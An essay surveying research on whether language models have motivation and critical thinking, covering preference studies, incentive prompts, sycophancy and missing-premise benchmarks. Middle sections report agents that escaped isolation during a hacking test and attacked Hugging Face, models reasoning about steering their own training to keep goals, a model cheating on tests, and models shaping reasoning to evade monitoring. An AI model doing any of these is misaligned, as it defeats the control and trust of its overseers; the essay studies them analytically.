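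Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards a goal. Four other things often accompany it and are easy to mistake for it:

- A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. A woman may prefer a dry summer to a wet one without this making her do anything.
- A *reason* counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A smoker with a bad cough has a reason to stop even if he has no inclination to.
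- A *training reward* is a score that an algorithm uses to adjust a model's weights. It shapes what the model later does, but the model need not aim at it. Evolution favoured a taste for sugar because sugar helped our ancestors survive, yet people eat cake without thinking about survival.
- An *instruction* tells someone what to do. It moves only those who are disposed to follow it.

All four may have been present in the job with the 80 files. If asked, the agent would probably have chosen 80 checked files over 11. Any faults in the unopened files were a reason to open them, and the user had told the agent to do so. Training may have rewarded reports that looked complete. These don't explain why the agent kept opening files up to the eleventh and then stopped, which is what a claim about its motivation has to explain.

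### From preferences to desires

Researchers measure a model's preferences by asking it, thousands of times, which of two outcomes it prefers. The answers usually fit a single ranking, and some people have concluded that models have values much as humans do. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A model's reports of what it wants are stable, and its choices between outcomes are coherent.
2. The best explanation is that the model has desires, which its reports and choices express.
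3. A desire for an outcome moves whoever has it to work for that outcome when work would help.
4. So the model will do better work when good work brings about an outcome it ranks highly.

The conclusion is a prediction that an experiment can test. If it is false even though the reports and choices are stable, then either the reports and choices do not express desires or desires need not influence behaviour.

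Some philosophers would accept that a desire can exist without ever affecting behaviour. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that care deeply about the weather but cannot act. A model, however, can act on a desire if a better essay would bring about what it wants, so we would still need to explain why it didn't write one.

It is easier to doubt that coherent answers show that a model has desires. A historian could consistently rank a hundred battles by importance without wanting any of them to have happened. A model trained on text full of people's judgements about better and worse outcomes could learn to rank outcomes in the same detached way. Even an interpretationist, who ascribes whatever desires best explain a system's behaviour, would want to see behaviour other than answers to questions.

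### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small models from Meta and Mistral, all of which were old by the time the results appeared. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated it was to do each of 1,305 sub-tasks in 15 categories. The sub-tasks ranged from explaining code to counting from one to a billion.

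The ratings covered the whole scale, and task category accounted for 68 per cent of their variation. Coding tasks scored high and repetitive ones low. A second round of questions produced nearly the same ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88. Ratings from four of the models typically changed by about five points between rounds, and those from Meta's Llama by about 16.

The models also did the tasks, and an LLM judge scored the results on seven qualities, including completeness, attention to detail and apparent effort. Nahum and colleagues asked about motivation in four ways, and the ratings correlated with the average score at between 0.33 and 0.41, so they account for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in judged performance. Ratings that models gave before the task correlated at 0.33. The highest correlation, 0.41, came from asking a model after it had finished how motivated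 it had been. By then its answer was part of its input, so it may partly have been rating the quality of that answer.

In another experiment, models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. They usually picked the one they had separately rated higher. When a model picked the same task on both of two attempts, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The experimenters stopped each model once it had named its choice and briefly justified it. The model had no way of knowing that they would, so the choice was not merely hypothetical. The experiment shows that models' ratings usually match their stated choices, but not whether models would work harder on the tasks they pick.

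The ratings might also reflect competence. A schoolgirl who prefers maths to French, and gets better marks in it, may simply know what she is good at. The tasks deliberately included some that a language model can't or shouldn't do, and a model that rates those low will seem to be reporting a lack of motivation that then affects its work. The models' own explanations partly support this reading. Nahum and colleagues had them rate each task for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear, and the answers fell into two groups, one about wanting to do the task and the other about being able to. Both helped to predict the overall rating.

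Competence can't explain every rating, though, because the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which no chatbot can do. That looks more like repeating what people say about volunteering. A better test would be to compare tasks that a model does equally well and check whether it still does slightly more on those it rates higher.

In the study, 162 people also rated 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical human would be, and the others estimated this for a typical AI system. The models' ratings correlated with the estimates for humans at 0.47 and with those for AI systems at 0.39, although the two sets of estimates were not detectably related to each other. Because the participants were guessing about others' motivation rather than reporting their own, these correlations show that the models' ratings resemble common beliefs about motivation, which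 a model could learn from text without being motivated by anything.

### Discouraging a model is easier than encouraging it

Competence is a poor explanation for different results when the task stays the same and only the motivation varies. Nahum and colleagues varied the motivation by putting one of ten short messages before each task. In one, they promised $1,000 for success, and in another they said that the task was probably too hard and that there was "no point in trying hard".

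Encouraging messages raised the models' reported motivation, and discouraging ones lowered it by more. After discouraging messages, models also wrote less, and the judge gave them lower scores for effort and overall performance. Encouraging messages helped some models on some measures and had no effect on others. But for every model except Llama, the threat of losing money had a larger effect than the promise of gaining it. People also tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, though a model could have learned this pattern from text about people.

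This asymmetry has an ordinary explanation. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try, and an obedient model would do less. The promise of $1,000 includes no such hint about how to do the task.

Nahum and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* they had motivation, and they leave open whether any inner state corresponds to it. The models' ratings and choices support this claim well, but the quality of their work supports it only weakly, because the messages meant to increase motivation reliably increased only the motivation that the models reported.

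### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) more directly tested the argument that a model's preferences show it has desires. They kept the task fixed and changed only what would happen in the world if the model did it well.

They started by measuring the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned people of different religions, people of different countries, animals of different species, and government policies. For example, a model had to choose between saving 60 giant pandas and saving some number of another animal. A statistical method due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone turns such choices into a number for each outcome, its *utility*. In a simple version,

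probability of choosing A over B = Φ((utility of A − utility of B) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point and *s* reflects how much the choices vary. If *s* is 1, a model chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time when the gap in utility is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when it is 2.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Most rankings were sensible. Models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and saving humans to saving cockroaches. GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro valued saving one AI about as much as saving one cockroach. Other rankings were disturbing. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Presumably no developer intended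 this. If such rankings influenced how well models work, some users could get worse help for reasons nobody had told them.

The experiment also needed tasks on which models could do better if they tried harder. This ruled out standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where even a very emphatic prompt produced no improvement, apparently because the models were already doing their best. Four writing tasks left room for improvement: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese.

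In the main experiment, each model entered a writing competition. The prompt said that if the model's piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, and that the judges would see only the piece. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three LLM judges then compared the two without knowing which outcome each was written for. They saw each pair in both orders, because judges can favour whichever text comes first.

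Three more comparisons used nearly the same set-up. In the first, the cause was always a children's hospital, and half the prompts ended by urging the model to take the greatest possible care and "produce the strongest essay you are capable of". The second compared the line "You are a world-class essayist" with "You are a skilled essayist", adapted to each task. The third compared a competition whose sponsor would fund something harmful, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor.

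| Prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to try as hard as it can | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The share for preferred outcomes was very close to 50 per cent, the value that means the prompt made no difference. Preferred outcomes gave no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to try harder gave one in 25.

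The table leaves out ties, and the judges preferred one piece to the other in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison. If each tie counts as half a win, the share of wins for preferred outcomes falls to about 50.6 per cent. The interval still allows for a small effect, but not one close to the effect of telling the model to try.

Exhortation lengthened incident reports by about 66 words and essays by about 17, and both used more rare words. LLM judges tended to prefer longer pieces, so some of the 76.8 per cent may reflect length rather than quality. But a separate model that rated specific qualities also scored the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations as more fluent. At least in writing, then, the models could do better than they did without exhortation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Belotti and colleagues that models always exert the maximum effort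 their architecture allows, although the lack of improvement in mathematics and science fits that claim well.

### Possible reasons for the null result

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking of outcomes is no evidence that those outcomes motivate the model. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* goes a little further, concluding that we should assume these models have no desires until someone finds evidence that they do.

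The experimenters considered several less interesting explanations. The preferred outcomes might not have been attractive enough, but pieces did not reliably improve as the gap in utility grew, and even those written to save 1,000 lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake. The models might already have been doing their best, but exhorting them easily improved their writing over the same baseline that preferred outcomes failed to beat. The models might also have needed time to consider what was at stake, but letting them reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

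A reader of the post objected that a model could probably tell that the scenario was fake, and so would have no reason to work harder for the prize. The reply was that the models' work did change when the same kind of competition involved harmful causes. When the models reasoned before writing, they also expressed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion, according to two other models that read the reasoning.

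The argument from harmful causes is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to avoid helping with weapons, and that aversion might operate whether or not the model believes the sponsor is real. A person asked to write a competition essay to fund bioweapons might also write a half-hearted one while suspecting a hoax. Visible reasoning is more relevant evidence, but it often omits things that affect what models do. Researchers could look inside a model for signs that it registers the scenario as fictional, as the reader suggested, and check whether preferred outcomes have an effect when those signs are absent.

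The harmful causes also raise a problem for the conclusion. If a model does worse work when success would fund a bioweapon, then the outcome, or at least its description, affects how well it works. Something similar may have happened in the main experiment. Preferred outcomes won 57.3 per cent of comparisons in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in utility. The post attributes this to poor work for policies that models ranked very low, such as a total ban on abortion. These models may therefore do worse work for causes they find wrong, but work no harder for a good cause than for an indifferent one. Such aversions are also motives, and the experiment gives much less clear evidence against them than against desires for outcomes that a model ranks highly.

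The models were not compared with people. A professional translator might do equally good work whether her fee went to help pandas or jellyfish, and we would not conclude that she cared about neither, because her professional standards would leave little room for the cause to affect her work. This explanation does not apply to the models, however, because their response to exhortation shows that their work had room to improve.

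### Motivation or obedience

Zhou and Ackerman say that exhortation can "motivate" a model, but an exhortation is also an instruction. A model that simply follows instructions would write a better essay when told to write the strongest one it can, whatever its motivation. The exhortation also adds information, since "write an essay" doesn't specify how good the essay should be.

Incentives that contain no instruction to try harder can help separate motivation from obedience, but most have had little effect. A 50-cent bonus offered by Belotti and colleagues left accuracy unchanged, encouraging messages in the study by Nahum and colleagues had uneven effects, and the sponsor's good causes, such as rescuing pandas, had none. However, the threat of losing money raised effort in most models, and the promise of credit for partial work changed how DeepSeek and Qwen behaved. Partial credit affects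 the score for the task itself, which training gives models good reason to respond to, while rescuing pandas has presumably never affected a model's score.

An obedient model can still have motivation on the definition used here, because whatever makes it follow instructions also starts, directs and sustains its behaviour. We could say that such a model has one very general motive, to do what the user asks. It would lack a motive of its own that persists when it has no instructions or is told to do something else.

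An experiment could distinguish caring about an outcome from obeying instructions. Suppose a prompt says that an ordinary essay will do, but that the best essay will save 1,000 lives. Someone who cared about those lives would write a better essay than the instructions required, while someone who was merely obedient would write an ordinary one. Until a model passes such a test, obedience is the simpler explanation for most of the effect of urging models to try harder.

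### Where preferences do affect behaviour

A model's preferences can influence its statements without influencing its effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested for both effects. They measured how five leading models, which they did not name, ranked 72 potential donation recipients. Two methods of asking gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

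In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients deserved a donation. The models' advice closely matched their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, although they were not told to use those preferences. Models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. The reasons they gave did not always reflect this. When three of the models refused to choose between recipients they liked, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision, but they gave this reason much less consistently for recipients they disliked.

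The close match between preferences and advice is less impressive than the figures make it seem, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are very similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same learned associations. The finding still matters to users, who may take such advice to be neutral.

The models' preferences between recipients had little measurable effect on their effort. Slama and colleagues gave the models thousands of yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The larger of the two gains was from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking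 puzzles, preferences made no detectable difference, though there were too few attempts to detect a small one.

The experimenters offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences whenever the task is to help a user. If so, preferences might affect behaviour more where that training is weaker. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations that could never drive much behaviour. The experimenters kept visible reasoning to a minimum, so the results describe quick responses, not considered plans.

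By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persistence is arguably a better measure of motivation than essay quality, because part of what motivation does is sustain behaviour. If the argument from preferences to desires is right, we would expect an agent to give up sooner when the money goes to a cause it ranks low, so this result is worth replicating with the same models and causes that Zhou and Ackerman used.

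Games also test whether models' self-reports match their choices, because those choices affect both the model and others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to predict how they would play the final round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received. A model's answers are therefore a particularly poor guide to how much it cares about its own gain.

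*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes *consequence knowledge*, the ability to explain what would happen, from *consequence salience*, the degree to which that information influences what an agent does at the moment of action. A model that ranks saving 1,000 lives above saving one, but writes the same essay whichever is at stake, has the knowledge without the salience.

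### Why agents joined an attack

Investigators of real incidents have to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did, because they cannot offer the agents a choice of prizes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent was supposed to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

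The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier described agents that stop early. They found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags but held back because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Most of the agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

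The two motives call for different safeguards. If the agents wanted solutions, moving the solutions out of reach should have prevented the attack. If they wanted to understand the scorer, moving the solutions would have made little difference, but explaining the scorer to them might have removed their reason to look.

The evidence was about 1,300 records of agents' actions and visible reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. These classifiers found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Twenty-one agents mentioned helping their peers. When the classifiers had to name one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

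These figures are tentative. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they considered the two main motives hard to tell apart. The classifiers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 per cent of the attackers, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Nobody changed an agent's belief about the scorer to see whether it would still join. The DeepSeek researchers had done that kind of experiment by restarting a run with a different notice about testing.

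Dozens of the agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. One wrote that doing so would be "altruistic". Such sacrifices are better evidence of a motive than stated reasons alone, because the agent appears to give up something it was pursuing. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. Another agent, which still hoped to succeed, abandoned a similar experiment after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group.

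Here too, it is hard to tell motivation from obedience. One volunteer reasoned that "we should obey collective", and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that treats messages from other agents as instructions could look altruistic without caring what happens to its peers. A test would have to separate the two, for instance by letting an agent discover that its peers need help when nobody has asked for any.

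The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigation covered only the motives, because their origins in training were outside the agreed scope.

### Models that consider their own training

A model's motives might also concern its own future. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes change their current behavior because of how it will affect later checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). They sometimes describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model that reasons this way might be protecting goals it believes its developers want, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

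This possibility matters for the difference between a training reward and a motive. A reward normally changes a model whether or not the model considers it. If a model anticipates the change and acts to influence it, its goals include how it is trained. This apparent goal is also far removed from finishing the current task, so a user's instruction or a wish for a high score on that task would not easily explain it.

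Researchers can look for such a motive in a model's visible reasoning, but that reasoning is hard to interpret. OpenAI, working with the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that its models' reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate late in training that researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether a model thought it was in training. A model may also recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour earns a reward. If it misunderstands what its developers want or how training works, it might try to protect a goal and end up weakening it.

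A sentence about protecting a goal might also have no effect on what the model does next. When researchers deleted DeepSeek's remarks that it just wanted to pass, it cheated nearly as often as before. Researchers could test passages about protecting a goal the same way, by restarting training episodes from just before such a passage, having the model continue without it, and comparing the model's actions. If the actions stayed the same, the motive the model wrote about would not have influenced them.

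## Critical thinking: skill, disposition and the evidence for each

The user with the 80 files asked Claude Code to flag the problems in each one. That job requires opening each file and judging whether its contents are sound. It may also require noticing something nobody asked about, such as two files that contradict each other. Teachers and philosophers call this critical thinking, and they have long disagreed about whether it is only a skill or also includes the disposition to use that skill unprompted.

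### Definitions

In 1962 the philosopher Robert Ennis defined critical thinking as the correct assessing of statements, which is a skill. In *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (2011), he defined it more broadly as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do", and he listed dispositions alongside abilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats the many rival definitions as versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. It borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey. A student on a ferry saw a long white pole sticking out from the upper deck and took it for a flagpole. But the pole was nearly horizontal and had no pulley or cord, and the boat flew its flags elsewhere. After considering several other uses, the student concluded that the pole showed the pilot which way the boat was pointing.

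Someone who accepts the first idea that comes to mind is not thinking critically, and neither is someone who suspends judgement however strong the evidence. The encyclopedia also excludes the routine use of an algorithm, so a calculator does not think critically even if it never makes a mistake.

Siegel (2023), in *Rational Thinking and Intellectually Virtuous Thinking*, describes a critical thinker as someone who is "appropriately moved by reasons". This takes the ability to assess reasons and what he calls the *critical spirit*, a group of dispositions that includes seeking reasons and acting on the result of assessing them. He argues that ability alone is not enough because someone may have it without routinely using it.

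*Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) summarises the best-known attempt to settle the definition, a project for the American Philosophical Association. Between 1988 and 1989, 46 experts answered six rounds of questions and read one another's arguments with the names removed. They agreed on six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation, which means checking and correcting one's own thinking. They disagreed about whether attitudes such as inquisitiveness and honesty about one's own biases are part of the meaning of "critical thinking". The 61 per cent who thought so would not call a skilled but "mentally lazy" person a critical thinker. Another 30 per cent used the term only for the process of judging. For them, a sophist who argues skilfully to deceive is a critical thinker, though not a good one.

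Both groups could accept the same facts about the sophist and still disagree about the word, so it is more useful to look for the skill and the disposition separately. Facione notes in *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking* that theorists have hypothesised that the two go together in people, but we should not assume that they do in a model. Even a person can have one without the other. A bored referee may be able to find the error in a paper but not look for it, while a conspiracy theorist questions every official report but assesses the answers badly.

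### Skill in the service of prejudice

The philosopher Richard Paul worried about people who apply their critical thinking skills only to views they already reject. He called this critical thinking in the *weak* sense. A student who learns to spot fallacies may just get better at defending what she already believed, and the Foundation for Critical Thinking warns that people often use such skills to rationalise prejudice and vested interest. Critical thinking in the *strong* sense includes fair-mindedness, so the thinker also examines her own assumptions and tries to understand opposing views as their supporters do.

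Mitchell (2022), in *On the Invidious Distinction Between Weak and Strong Critical Thinking*, objects that understanding another person's view does not require goodwill towards them, since a con artist needs to know exactly how things look to his victim. This is a good objection to making fairness towards others part of the definition, but it does not remove Paul's worry about self-deception. A con artist who believes his own convenient stories is thinking badly even by selfish standards. DeepSeek v4 Pro resembled that self-deceived con artist when it estimated that its charts were just fast enough to submit.

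Some philosophers think critical thinking requires more than a disposition. Jason Baehr holds that intellectual virtues must come from a love of knowledge, truth or understanding. Siegel replies that someone can think critically out of duty or idle curiosity, and he doubts that these virtues have a characteristic feeling. If Siegel is right, a language model could have the critical spirit without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires more, saying that critical thinkers must value and enjoy thinking things through and that mere habit is unlikely to sustain the disposition. That may be true of people, who get tired and bored. We could test whether a model's habit needs such support by seeing how its behaviour holds up over long jobs, without settling whether it enjoys thinking.

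### The case against models

One can combine several common doubts into a single argument:

1. A critical thinker judges from a lasting point of view, with beliefs that it tries to keep consistent.
2. It has initiative, so it raises questions that nobody has put to it.
3. Its conclusions depend on the reasons it gives for them.
4. Language models lack a lasting point of view and initiative, and the reasons they write may not be what produces their answers.
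5. So language models do not think critically.

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) supports the doubts about point of view and initiative. It reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments about how they work and whether language models help. Those who had hardly used a model tried GPT-4 during the interview. None of the philosophers was convinced that models could reliably help with the parts of philosophy that require critical thinking. They complained that models avoided taking positions, apologised at once when challenged, and were easy to talk into contradicting themselves. One called the models "cowardly". The philosophers also complained that models forgot earlier conversations and answered questions without asking any.

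Ye and colleagues summarised these complaints as a lack of *selfhood* and *initiative*. Selfhood means having perspectives, beliefs and memories that last for a while and using them consistently in judgements. Initiative means setting and acting on goals that may differ from the user's.

The interviews are good evidence of how useful GPT-4 was to philosophers, but not of whether it thought critically. Ye and colleagues count books as high in initiative, because a book follows its author's line of thought whatever the reader wants. A book can therefore be an excellent tool for critical thinking even though it doesn't think. Conversely, a brilliant colleague who only answers the questions she is asked might be a poor companion for open-ended philosophy.

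Requiring a critical thinker to have a lasting point of view is too strict if it means remembering earlier conversations, since a person with severe amnesia can still find the flaw in an argument. But a critical thinker does need to hold a position for as long as the reasons for it stand. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that five chatbots of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user expressed doubt without giving any new reason. This failure, which researchers call sycophancy, is evidence against a critical spirit however much memory a model has. Sharma and colleagues traced part of it to training, because human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

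The complaint that language models lack initiative is no longer true in general. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set out to learn how an automated scorer worked, although nobody had asked them to. Critical thinking requires a narrower kind of initiative, the willingness to question a task when something is wrong with it. Researchers can test for that by giving a model a faulty question without mentioning the fault.

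### Visible reasoning as evidence of reasons

The remaining doubt concerns how a model reaches its answer. In *Not by Skill Alone*, Siegel (1993) argues that we cannot judge a thinker only by her results, because a good theory can come from an uncritical process. He was replying to the writer Connie Missimer, who had argued that critical thinking is a matter of skill alone, pointing out that great thinkers such as Newton and Marx had serious faults of character. Siegel replied that critical thinking requires weighing evidence fairly and taking objections seriously, and that most of those faults were irrelevant to this, since being rude or cheating tradesmen does not make someone's physics or economics less critical.

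A model's visible reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. When researchers removed DeepSeek's remarks about wanting to pass a test, the model kept cheating nearly as often. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore work through a problem without writing any reasons, or write a careful argument that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

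People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right and explained their choice by its quality. Asking people why they did something is therefore not always the way to find out, but we don't conclude that they never act for reasons.

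A better method is to change the reasons and see whether the answer changes. If a model objects to a question because two figures in it conflict, correcting one figure should remove the objection, but changing the characters' names should not. A model that passes many such tests is moved by reasons in the as-if sense, whatever explanation it gives. The functional claim also needs evidence from inside the model, for instance that part of the computation represents the conflict and that suppressing that part removes the objection.

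### Questions with a missing premise

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice that a question has no answer. Its simplest example was "What is the value of *a*?", with no further information. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

Fan and colleagues built 990 such questions. Some were formulas with undefined variables, and others attached the question from one school problem to the text of another. They made most of the rest by deleting a necessary number from a sound problem. An LLM judge then checked whether each model pointed out what was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it. The results below are for the 582 problems they made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

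| Model | Average tokens, sound question | Average tokens, missing premise | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no visible reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 used over two and a half times as many tokens when a premise was missing, but pointed this out much less often than GPT-4o. Reasoning models often noticed the problem early but did not commit to that judgement, and kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. More effort, in the sense of capacity used, therefore did not lead to more critical thinking.

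Fan and colleagues concluded that most reasoning models lacked critical thinking and blamed how developers train them. That conclusion is too general, because o1 reasons at length and still caught more of these gaps than any non-reasoning model. They also wrote that people are often immune to such questions, which is doubtful. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an age from the numbers. They had learned that a question in a mathematics lesson has an answer, and a model trained on thousands of solvable problems may have learned the same.

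### Fifty library books

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating skill from disposition by giving models the same faulty problem with and without an instruction to check it. In one problem, models had to work out how many of a library's 50 books are in Spanish. Half the books are in English, 10 per cent are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20 per cent.

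The answer is 20 books if the figure is 10 per cent, and 15 if it is 20 per cent. One response gave 20 and did not mention the conflict. Another pointed out the contradiction, explained that it would use the later figure, and answered 15. Only the second response lets the user discover her mistake.

The benchmark has 1,200 basic problems at three levels of difficulty, with four kinds of fault. The faults include direct contradictions, false inferences from the given facts, and worked solutions with an error in the middle. Fifteen models received each problem in a sound version, a faulty version, and a faulty version with an explicit instruction to check for errors. An LLM judge counted an answer as a success only if it identified the fault. Models identified the fault in 4.0 to 40.5 per cent of cases without the instruction, and in 53.5 to 77.9 per cent with it.

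The unprompted rate divided by the instructed rate is a rough measure of disposition, meaning the share of a model's demonstrated skill that it used without being told to.

| Model | Fault raised unprompted | Fault raised when told to check | Unprompted as a share of instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% | 39% |
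| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best of the 15 models at finding faults when told to look, but the worst at raising them otherwise. This pattern fits a model that has the skill but almost no disposition to use it. However, the gap is partly a failure to tell the user rather than a failure to think, because some models noticed a fault while reasoning and left it out of their answer. Li and colleagues also never asked models to check a sound problem for errors, so their results don't show how many faults the models would have invented.

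In a small experiment reported in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 explanations written by a language model. The experimenters had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of them, and the participants knew that their task was to find out whether the model was right. Their estimated chance of catching a wrong conclusion was 54 per cent for medium-length explanations, 25 per cent for short ones and 31 per cent for long ones. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but people whose job is to check evidently miss many errors too.

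### Later models and the same failure

The models in these two studies are now old, and recent ones do better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) paired each sound engineering problem with a version in which one changed fact made the situation impossible, such as a beam carrying more than the load at which it would collapse. Three recent models each rejected between 23 and 28 of the 30 impossible problems.

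The test format may explain part of the improvement. The models had to end every answer with "solved" or "cannot solve", which hints that some problems may have no solution. Ordinary user requests don't include this hint. The paper also cites earlier work in which models went along with illogical requests that they knew to be wrong. Some of them refused more often once they had explicit permission, which suggests that they had the skill but lacked the disposition.

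Models are still easy to mislead with a false detail that helps them answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem about a man called Jones that contains no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the information given was not enough to work this out. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price was not in the problem.

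The second answer is reasonable in one way, because "given that" can introduce a supposition, and a person might accept the price for the sake of the question. It is harder to excuse models for sometimes writing that a passage from a reading test stated the invented fact, when only the question had. A user who had misremembered a figure would then believe that the document confirmed it.

Telling models to be more critical helps, but it introduces other mistakes. *PremiseSQL* (2026) describes tests in which models turned questions into database queries, and some questions rested on false assumptions about the data. With stronger instructions to criticise the question, models less often filled gaps without saying so, but more of their remaining failures came from reading too much into limited evidence about what the database contained. Because the instruction made models more suspicious without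 making them equally careful, developers can achieve only so much by adding "check the premises first" to every job. It may still be worth including, because users who write a faulty question usually don't know it is faulty.

Models also have to examine their own assumptions. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares models with human experts in mathematical modelling, which requires choosing and defending simplifying assumptions. When a model scored badly on its assumptions, it had usually not tested them (about 78 to 83 per cent of cases), and the assumptions were rarely unrealistic (fewer than 6 per cent). These percentages cover only the low-scoring cases, so they don't measure how often models fail.

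### Finding errors in experts' answers

In 2023, language models had trouble finding mistakes. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge answers to problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Only large models did noticeably better than guessing, and even the best struggled to judge their own answers.

Today's models are far more skilled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave the same model 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its correct answers had initially been marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

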